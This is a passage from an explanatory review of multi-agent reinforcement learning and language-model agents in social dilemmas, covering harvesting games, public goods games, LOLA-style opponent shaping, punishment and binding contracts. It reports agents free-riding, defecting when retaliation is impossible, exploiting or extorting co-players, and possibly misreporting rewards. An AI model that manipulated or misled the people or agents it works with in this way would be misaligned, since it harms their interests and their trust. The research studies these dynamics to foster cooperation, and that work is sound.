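3. played an episode with each pair, and
4. averaged the returns to fill in the payoff table, repeating until the averages settled.

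### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and every apple reappears after a fixed delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself while the other agent is gone.

Leibo and colleagues trained independent Q-learners with neural networks for 40 million steps, varying how long apples took to regrow and how long a hit removed a rival. The agents shot more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. When apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, the agents had no reason to fight.

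Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed comes from the chance to take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone, whereas two aggressive agents tend to remove each other in turn, so each gets some.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves made more joint captures when this extra reward was larger or the distance was greater. Some cooperated by meeting first and hunting together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a game of Chicken.

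Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each skill is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it has to learn to aim. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is the simpler policy, and hunting together requires an agent to keep track of its partner. A payoff table can't predict this difference, because both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

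In both games, agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting brings rewards only later, once the rival has gone. Agents in both games defected less when they learned from a larger store of past experience.

### Dilemmas with many players

With more than two players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead compare what one more cooperator and one more defector would earn. Let C(k) be the payoff to a player who cooperates when k of the others do, and D(k) the payoff to a player who defects. A game with N players is a social dilemma if

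1. C(N − 1) > D(0), so everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection,
2. C(N − 1) > C(0), so everyone prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone, and
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

With two players, C(1), D(1), D(0) and C(0) are R, T, P and S. This version has no condition about taking turns.

A Schelling diagram plots C(k) and D(k) as two lines, with the number of other cooperators along the bottom. A public goods game gives a simple example. Seven players each have 20 tokens and can put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and all seven share it equally, so a player who contributes a token gets back only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 of it. If each player contributes everything or nothing, the payoffs are:

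| Other contributors | 0 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff for contributing | 4.6 | 18.3 | 32 |
| Payoff for keeping the tokens | 20 | 33.7 | 47.4 |

The defectors' line is 15.4 higher everywhere, so a player gains by keeping the tokens whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore at the left edge, where nobody contributes and everyone has 20. If everyone contributed, at the right edge, each would have 32. In a stag hunt, the lines cross and the cooperators' line is higher on the right, so both edges are equilibria. In Chicken, the cooperators' line is higher on the left and the defectors' line is higher on the right, which leads to a mixture of cooperation and defection.

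### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is the apple-collecting game of Perolat and colleagues, in which the stock collapsed once the agents had learned to harvest quickly. At each step, an empty spot grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| More than 4 | 10% |

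An agent that takes one of five apples in a patch gets a reward of 1 and halves the regrowth around it. Suppose the group loses four future apples as a result, and all agents have an equal chance of collecting any apple that grows. A lone agent would gain 1 and lose 4. With seven agents, the one that takes the apple loses only 4/7 of an apple on average, so it still comes out ahead, while the other six bear the rest of the loss. If it holds back, another agent may take the apple anyway.

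Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, started with one agent on a small map and added others one at a time. The single agent learned to harvest at a nearly ideal rate, and groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five repetitions. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed. Overharvesting brought agents more reward at first, but once every agent did it, they stripped the patches early in the episode and all of them received less.

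When Perolat and colleagues' agents had no beam for removing rivals from the game, they often used up the apples before the episode ended. When only one of twelve agents had a beam, it drove the others out of part of the map, harvested that area sustainably and earned more than they did. The others used up the apples on most of the remaining land.

A Schelling diagram from late in training compares the returns of agents that shoot with those of agents that don't. Shooting always gave an agent a higher return, so in equilibrium everyone would shoot. The average return was highest when seven agents did not shoot. Some shooting helped the group by reducing the number of harvesters, but self-interest led agents to shoot too much.

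### Cleanup

Agents cooperate in Commons Harvest by holding back, but in Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues designed for five agents, some agents have to clean a river. The river supplies water to a field some distance away where apples grow, and each apple is worth a reward of 1. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, which stops when the river is dirty enough. Each episode starts just past that point, so no agent can earn anything until one of them cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples.

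Suppose two agents clean and three harvest, and the field produces 90 apples per period, or 30 for each harvester. If one cleaner leaves to harvest, production eventually falls to 50 and each of the four harvesters gets 12.5. The agent that left gains 12.5, but the group loses 40. The remaining cleaner earns nothing by cleaning, so it also has an incentive to leave, and once it does, production stops.

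The temptation is even stronger in the short run, because the river takes time to fill. While production is still at 90, the first agent to leave collects 22.5. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defection is the best policy over a short enough period, as it is in Cleanup and Commons Harvest. A learner has to connect a small gain now with a loss that comes much later and depends partly on what others do.

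Hughes and colleagues tested whether both games were social dilemmas by forcing some agents to cooperate or defect. In the harvesting game, they blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting Schelling diagrams met the conditions for a social dilemma. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game.

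Willis and colleagues observed partial cooperation in a seven-player version of the game. Three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when pollution had stopped the apples from growing. The agents had already learned to clean in a single-player version, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why they stopped cleaning.

### Language models in social dilemmas

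Since at least 2023, researchers have also put language models into games like these. These agents receive the rules and the history as text and choose a move, usually without learning by trial and error during the game. Their behaviour therefore reflects earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is a fishing game for several agents. The lake holds up to 100 fish, and the fish left after each round double, up to that limit. Five agents can therefore take 10 each every round. If one takes 11, the next round starts with only 98 fish, and the group must catch two fewer to restore the stock. If the agents share that reduction equally, the one that took the extra fish loses 0.4 of a fish and still gains 0.6 overall. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models Piatti's group tested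 sustained the resource. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds that the larger closed models survived more often.

Newer models still fail regularly. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishing game where each of five agents needs seven fish per round to stay in. The lake could supply 50 fish per round and the agents needed 35, but no agent starved in twelve rounds in only 52.5 per cent of 40 runs. In 27.5 per cent, no agent was left at the end or the fishery had already collapsed. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could barely feed everyone over the whole game, the share of runs without starvation fell to 5 per cent.

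Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had groups of seven language-model agents play the public goods game described above for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent also chose whether to join a subgroup whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Free-riders |
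|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

Llama and GPT-4o answered directly, while the o1 and o3 models were trained to reason step by step. Groups of o1-mini agents gradually stopped contributing. In one explanation, an agent described free-riding as the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting".

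Larger groups make free-riding more tempting. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies as code, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who copied whichever choice of model and attitude earned more. In their public goods game, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 2/n in a group of n, so the net loss is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Across their three games, selfish strategies came to dominate in the larger groups and welfare was low.

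### Does stronger reasoning make agents more selfish?

The public goods results suggest that it does, but the models compared differ in more than reasoning. Within o3-mini, where only the reasoning effort changed, average contributions rose from 9.3 to 12.6 as effort increased. Free-riding was highest at high effort, but that figure comes from one run.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models on many games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model explained more of this variation than the model's reasoning ability did. Over successive generations, cooperation fell in small OpenAI models and rose in Google models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the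 time in its ordinary version and 26.5 per cent in its reasoning version.

Some models also reasoned about when defection was safe. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

In the fishing game, reasoning can help a group survive, though sometimes at a member's expense. In Rehm's version, the lake eventually could not feed all five agents, and the agents could vote on their own laws. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. In all eleven successful runs, the group had reduced its membership.

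*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) suggests that these results are mixed because better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated payoffs reward. For example, an agent has a reason to hold back if it works out that the lake is about to collapse, and a reason to keep a token if it works out that contributing it returns 0.23. This fits o1-mini well, but it doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in a final round where defection earns more.

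### When defection is a failure to learn

A selfish outcome doesn't prove that selfishness paid. The agents may have missed a cooperative policy that would have earned each of them more.

Willis and colleagues found such a case in their 2025 experiments with reinforcement learners. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among several kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 shared among all five, or 0.4 each. Red gives the eater more immediately, but each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones therefore earns more later, as its co-players eat the new ones and share the reward. Agents trained directly in the five-player game still ate almost nothing but red ones.

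The Schelling diagram showed that agents were generally better off with the cooperative policy, so the game was not a social dilemma. The learners had failed to connect eating a mushroom with the rewards that arrived many steps later through other agents. When Willis and colleagues started with one agent and added the others gradually, the agents learned to eat green mushrooms. With fewer players, each agent's share of a green mushroom is larger, so the advantage of eating one is easier to discover.

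The chefs in Overcooked may be another example. They shared the reward for soup equally, so the supplier would probably have earned more by continuing to pass ingredients. Wolfpack also partly fits the objection, since larger networks made the wolves more cooperative.

Poor learning can also make agents look cooperative. In Gathering, agents with small networks were more peaceful because aiming was difficult for them. In Commons Harvest, the agents left plenty of apples at the start of training only because they moved at random. The apple supply then collapsed because they learned to harvest faster, which benefited the individual agent.

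A Schelling diagram can help separate the two explanations by showing whether an agent gains when it alone switches policy. Willis and colleagues found that in Commons Harvest, a defecting policy earned more than a cooperative one regardless of how many co-players cooperated. But the diagram covers only the policies that researchers include, so a game may look like a dilemma only because nobody has found the best cooperative policy.

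It is harder to tell whether a language model's move responds to the payoffs at all. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found that reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, although the game was the same. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* attributes most of the original GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, which fits the objection better than greed does.

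Cooperation can also be a mistake. In a trial by Downes and colleagues, agents took supplies from a common store and had to average at least 13.75 per round to stay solvent. Because of a design oversight, taking more did not harm the other agents. Even so, 13 of 60 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took too little and went bankrupt.

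## How can agents with separate rewards be brought to cooperate?

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns an agent the higher reward, so better learning will not make it cooperate. Researchers have instead changed agents' reward functions, trained agents to influence how their co-players learn, let them reward and punish one another, and let them sign binding contracts.

### Envy and guilt

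In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes enough to give up money to avoid them. In their model, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over the other N − 1 players. The α term is a penalty for having less than others, loosely called envy, and the β term is a penalty for having more, loosely called guilt.

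In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with guilt weight β now gets 5 − 5β for defecting against a cooperator. If β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so guilt removes greed as a motive to defect. Envy, weighted by α, makes fear worse, because a cooperator facing a defector gets −5α instead of 0. With enough guilt, the game becomes a stag hunt, so the players can still end up defecting. Envy helps only if the players have a way to punish.

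Hughes and colleagues adapted this formula to Markov games, where agents collect rewards at different times. Their agents compare running totals that fade,

eᵢ,ₜ = γλeᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + rᵢ,ₜ,

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Each agent can see everyone's total. The best results came with α at 5 and β at only 0.05. Such a small β can still matter because the agent pays the penalty at every step until its lead has faded. Suppose the totals shrink by 5 per cent per step and one agent eats an apple while the others eat nothing. Its guilt penalties are 0.05, 0.0475 and so on, and they add up to 1, which cancels the reward for the apple.

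The guilt term worked better in Cleanup, where someone has to clean a river before apples can grow. Groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members clean consistently, and the collective return was high. Envy did not help in that game. In the apple-harvesting game, guilt helped a little and envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious. Agents in both games could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50, and the envious agent fined those that overharvested.

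Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each game requires. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that cleaning reduces its guilt, because it gives the others more apples. A fine can discourage harvesting, but it does not make cleaning more attractive. In the harvesting game the agents need to hold back, and a fine discourages them at the moment they take too much. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the penalties for inequality. This suggests that inequity aversion works partly by giving agents an early signal of harm that would otherwise show up much later.

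Both kinds of preference have drawbacks. In the harvesting game, the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained from having more apples. Guilty agents avoided that waste, but selfish co-players could exploit them, so nearly the whole group had to be guilty. The values of α and β also carry over poorly to other games. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same values in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the agents failed to cooperate. With the payoffs in that experiment, β would have to exceed one-third to remove the incentive to defect against a cooperator in a single round.

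### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express this preference as an angle. The angle that an agent observes is

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

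If the agent has 5 and the others have nothing, the angle is 0°. If everyone has 3, it is 45°, and if the agent has nothing while the others have something, it is 90°. Each agent has a preferred angle θ*, and it maximises

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|,

where w sets how much the preference counts. McKee and colleagues call agents with a preferred angle of 0° individualistic, those at 45° prosocial and those at 90° altruistic. Under this formula, an individualistic agent is slightly worse than indifferent to others, because it pays a penalty whenever they earn anything.

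They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of the harvesting game in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same preferred angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. The table gives the average collective return at the end of training.

| Preferred angles | Harvesting | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
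| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

A preference for equal shares barely helped the agents in Cleanup. The angle measures only the ratio between an agent's reward and the others' rewards, so an agent with a target of 45° meets it equally well whether everyone has 1 apple or 100. Uniform altruists did best in the harvesting game, but a varied population earned more than three times as much as they did in Cleanup. Results varied widely between populations, with a standard deviation of 561 for the best Cleanup figure. McKee and colleagues also chose w by testing uniform altruists, which may have favoured the altruists in the comparison.

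The altruists' rewards were surprisingly unequal. A few agents collected most of the apples, while others neglected their own harvest to work for the group. These agents resemble the lazy agents of team games. They still do useful work, but they don't learn to adjust to different co-players.

### Tit-for-tat

Agents can also cooperate without any change to their preferences if they meet repeatedly. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Robert Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma made this strategy famous.

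Suppose an agent with discount factor γ plays against tit-for-tat. If it always cooperates, it earns 3 per round. If it defects once and then returns to cooperation, it gets 5 in that round and 0 in the next, instead of 3 and 3. Defecting once is worse if 5 is less than 3 + 3γ, which happens when γ is above two-thirds. Defecting forever is worse if γ is above one-half. A self-interested agent that cares enough about the future should therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat, and two such agents playing tit-for-tat are in equilibrium.

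However, a repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many equilibria, including mutual defection. Independent learners usually end up defecting because, early in training, a partner's moves depend little on the agent's past moves, and defecting against such a partner always earns more than cooperating.

Copying a co-player's last move is harder when cooperation is a whole policy rather than a single action. In 2017, Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained a cooperative and a defecting policy for each agent, which then switched between them according to the co-player's behaviour. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues objected that the designers had written reciprocity into the algorithm by hand. They wanted self-interested agents to discover it.

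### Learning to influence a learner

Their method, LOLA, starts from the observation that the co-player is also learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) their values. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step that the co-player is about to take to raise its own value, and η is its step size. The LOLA agent asks how well it will do after the co-player has learned from the current interaction. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can change its own behaviour to alter what the co-player learns. For small steps,

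V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂,

and with one parameter per agent, the LOLA agent moves θ₁ in the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the naive learner's update. In the second, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes, and the last factor measures how much agent 1 can alter the direction of agent 2's learning.

A simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the effect. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability k if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Their average payoffs per round are

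V₁ = 1 + 4q − kq − kq² and V₂ = 1 − q + 4kq − kq².

Let k and q both be 0.5. The naive term for agent 1 is −q − q² = −0.75, so a naive learner would reciprocate less. But agent 1's reward increases at a rate of 3 as q rises, and raising k increases agent 2's incentive to cooperate at a rate of 4 − 2q = 3. The LOLA update is therefore −0.75 + 9η. If η is 0.1, the update is +0.15, and agent 1 learns to reciprocate more purely because a more cooperative co-player will increase its own reward.

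Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each agent a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents matched tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from play, LOLA's match with tit-for-tat fell to 66 per cent.

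A selfish agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA. Switching from naive learning to LOLA improved an agent's payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. Predicting one level deeper, by assuming that the co-player also used LOLA, brought no further gain.

The second test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. If both agents take every coin, their expected score is 0. Naive learners took every coin, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. This result relied on each agent having access to the other's parameters. When the agents had to infer a model of each other from observed moves, the figure fell to around 60 per cent, where 50 per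 cent would mean no preference.

### LOLA's successors

LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. Two LOLA agents can therefore move away from a stable outcome that naive learners would have kept. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other's updates consistent.

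*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) offered an earlier remedy, which mixes LOLA with a more cautious rule called look-ahead. Look-ahead anticipates the co-player's next step without trying to influence it, and it has strong convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduced another variant, POLA. In the comparison by Altmann and colleagues, POLA agents cooperated more in the Coin Game than LOLA agents did. *LOQA* (2024) models the co-player as a Q-learner. All of these methods still need some assumption about how the co-player learns.

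Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a method from 2022, avoids this by treating the co-player's whole learning process as a game to be learned by trial and error. The shaping agent keeps its strategy fixed while its co-player updates many times, then adjusts that strategy to increase its own total reward over the whole period. It can therefore accept a loss now to get a more useful co-player later, whereas LOLA looks only one update ahead.

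In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied this idea to language models by training pairs of small Gemma 2 models on repeated two-action games. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after each episode. The shaper, which used a running summary of all the moves so far, updated only after the whole trial.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
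|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed payoff for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, the shaper led its co-player to the better equilibrium, where both gained. In the prisoner's dilemma, it exploited its co-player by cooperating often enough to keep the co-player cooperating, then gradually stopping. The co-player could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but ended up with 0.10. The collective return still rose from 2.00 to 4.06.

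The shaper produced mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only when Garcia Segura and colleagues raised its payoff for that outcome. They also considered setting its reward to the sum of both players' rewards, but this moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its co-player defects. An agent's ability to influence its co-players is therefore a poor predictor of whether the group will benefit, which depends on the game and the agent's objective.

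### How attempts at extortion can lead to cooperation

Two shapers can learn to cooperate, even though each would exploit an ordinary learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2025 explanation of why. Against a co-player that adapts to its experience, the most profitable strategy is extortion, which means cooperating just enough that the co-player does best by cooperating more, while keeping most of the gain. When two extorters play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both end up cooperating.

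Weis and colleagues tested whether this happens when agents have no built-in method for predicting a co-player's learning. Their agents were sequence models, which base each action on the whole episode so far. Each agent played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen rules. The agents were not told which kind of player they faced.

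The agents learned to cooperate with each other. To do well against the random players, they had to work out their co-player's rule during the episode and adapt to it, which made them open to extortion. An agent trained only against a frozen copy of one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. When two extorters then trained together, both became more cooperative.

Two changes to the training made the agents defect. In one, they trained only with another learning agent, so they had no reason to learn to adapt within an episode. In the other, they received their co-player's identity at the start and no longer needed to infer it. The method requires neither the co-player's parameters nor an assumption about its learning rule, but someone must arrange a varied set of training partners. The experiments cover only two players and two actions, so they do not show whether mutual extortion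 works in larger groups.

Ordinary training with separate rewards seems to make language models greedier. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect consistently in models from several families across a set of social dilemmas. In the same study, agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method descended from LOLA, cooperated with cooperators, punished defectors, and resisted exploitation even by agents trained specifically to exploit them.

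### Gifts and learned incentives

Agents may also reward one another for cooperating. The simplest scheme, gifting, gives each agent an extra action that transfers some of its reward to a co-player. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma promises the other a gift for cooperating. Once the other has cooperated, the first player does better by withholding the gift, and a co-player that expects this has no reason to trust the promise. In the paper's experiments, agents that could give gifts still defected.

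*Learning to Incentivize Other learning agents* introduces LIO, in which each agent learns a function that rewards co-players according to their actions. In another method, MATE, agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount x. A player who defects against a cooperator loses x and the cooperator gains x, while two cooperators gain 2x each. For this to work in a prisoner's dilemma, x must be at least as large as both P − S and (T − R)/3. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a token worth 1 is enough. If a change of units multiplies every payoff by ten, the token must be worth at least 10.

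Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE to avoid this dependence on scale. At each step,

1. an agent whose result was at least as good as it expected tells its neighbours what reward it received,
2. each neighbour replies with its own recent average minus that reward, and
3. the agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, while each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own.

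If a defector regularly gets 5 from a cooperator who gets 0, the reply is 0 − 5 = −5. This swaps their payoffs, giving the defector 0 and the cooperator 5. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, with 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 1 against a defector. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes none of these comparisons.

In some experiments the rewards changed during training, for example by growing steadily to five times their original size or shrinking to less than 2 per cent of it. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the Coin Game and in a harvesting game with 12 agents. With changing rewards, MATE's cooperation fell sharply in almost every test, and LIO's fell in all but the four-player Coin Game. DRIVE's fell only briefly, when the rewards were close to zero and there was hardly any dilemma left.

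DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, a weakness that Altmann and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that falsely reports a very low reward can impose an undeserved penalty on a neighbour and collect the difference. Separately, the proof that DRIVE makes cooperation dominant applies to the altered payoffs and doesn't guarantee that learning agents will learn to cooperate.

### Punishment

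Giving agents the means to punish is rarely enough to make them cooperate. In the selfish populations that McKee and colleagues trained, agents fined each other so often at first that total returns were negative. They soon stopped, since fining reduced their own reward, but they never learned to cooperate. Punishment is itself a kind of public good, because the punisher gives up reward and everyone benefits if the defector reforms.

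Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built a punishment rule into their agents. Each agent trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defection. It then penalises more harmful actions more heavily, and punishes a co-player less often if earlier penalties have failed to change that player's behaviour.

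Tang and colleagues calculate how large a fine must be to make contributing worthwhile in a public goods game with five players. Each player can contribute 1 to a pool that is tripled and divided equally. A contributor gets back 3/5 = 0.6 of that contribution, a net loss of 0.4. If each of the four others fines a defector δ, contributing is the better choice when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so δ must be above 0.1. In simulations, the agents cooperated fully once δ reached 0.3, even when imposing a full fine reduced each punisher's payoff by as much as 1.4.

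They also tested the method on four grid games. The table gives the collective return with the full method, with an untrained network in place of the one that identifies defection, and with punishment that never became less frequent.

| Game | Full method | Untrained network | Constant frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Clearing snow | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
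| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Identifying defection was essential, but adapting the frequency of punishment made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting and there was little left to punish. It did save money against a co-player that defected whatever happened to it.

These returns leave out the cost of punishment, which can be large. In the public goods game, Tang and colleagues set both the fine and its cost to the punisher at 0.7. When four agents punish one defector in full, the defector loses 2.8 and the punishers lose another 2.8. The total loss is 5.6, while the missing contribution cost the group only 2. Punishment on this scale is worthwhile only if the threat prevents most defection. The agents also don't decide whether to punish, so the experiment doesn't show that a selfish agent would bear the cost if it could leave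 punishment to others.

### Binding contracts

A contract can succeed where a promised gift fails because the agents agree to the transfer of reward before they act and cannot withdraw it afterwards. Christoffersen and colleagues define a contract as a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, with the transfers always adding up to zero. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the reward for each action.

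Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with a contract under which a defector pays 2.5 to a cooperator. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player now gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If the other player defects, cooperating gives 2.5 and defecting gives 1. Cooperation is therefore dominant, as it would be with any payment above 2. Both players have reason to sign, because without the contract they would defect and get 1 each.

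The same idea can pay for work that brings no direct reward. In the earlier Cleanup example, two agents clean while three harvest 30 apples each. Suppose a contract pays each cleaner 24 per period, with the other four agents contributing 6 each. Each cleaner then keeps 24 − 6 = 18, and each harvester keeps 30 − 12 = 18. A cleaner that switched to harvesting would get 22.5 − 6 = 16.5 at first, and less once the river became dirty.

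Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can solve the problem in any Markov game where all agents see the full state. If the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts has the highest possible sum of values. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any state onwards, which rules out empty threats. The proof has three main steps:

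1. No agent accepts a contract that leaves it worse off than having none. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total minus what the others would receive without a contract.
2. Some contract gives the proposer exactly this amount, by penalising every departure from the best joint policy and adding a payment on signing.
3. The proposer therefore chooses such a contract, and the agents follow the best joint policy.

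In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 without a contract and 3 if both cooperate, which gives the highest total, 6. The player who proposes a contract can demand a signing fee of 2 on top of the penalty for defection. After both cooperate, the proposer has 3 + 2 = 5 and the other player has 3 − 2 = 1. The proposer takes the entire gain of 4, and the other player is no better off than without the contract. Christoffersen and colleagues point out this unfairness. Limiting the size of transfers can reduce it but may also lower total welfare.

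The theorem needs several other conditions. Only one agent may propose a contract, because equilibria can be suboptimal if two or more can. The contract must be able to depend on whatever reveals a breach, which in general means everyone's actions. Something outside the game must enforce the payments. Agents must also be able to transfer rewards to each other in a common unit, like money.

The experiments covered groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. The researchers reduced each contract to a single number. In Cleanup, for example, the agents negotiated a payment of between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In another game, an ambulance that loses 100 for every step of delay is stuck behind cars that lose only 1 per step, and the cars have no reason to let it through unless it pays them.

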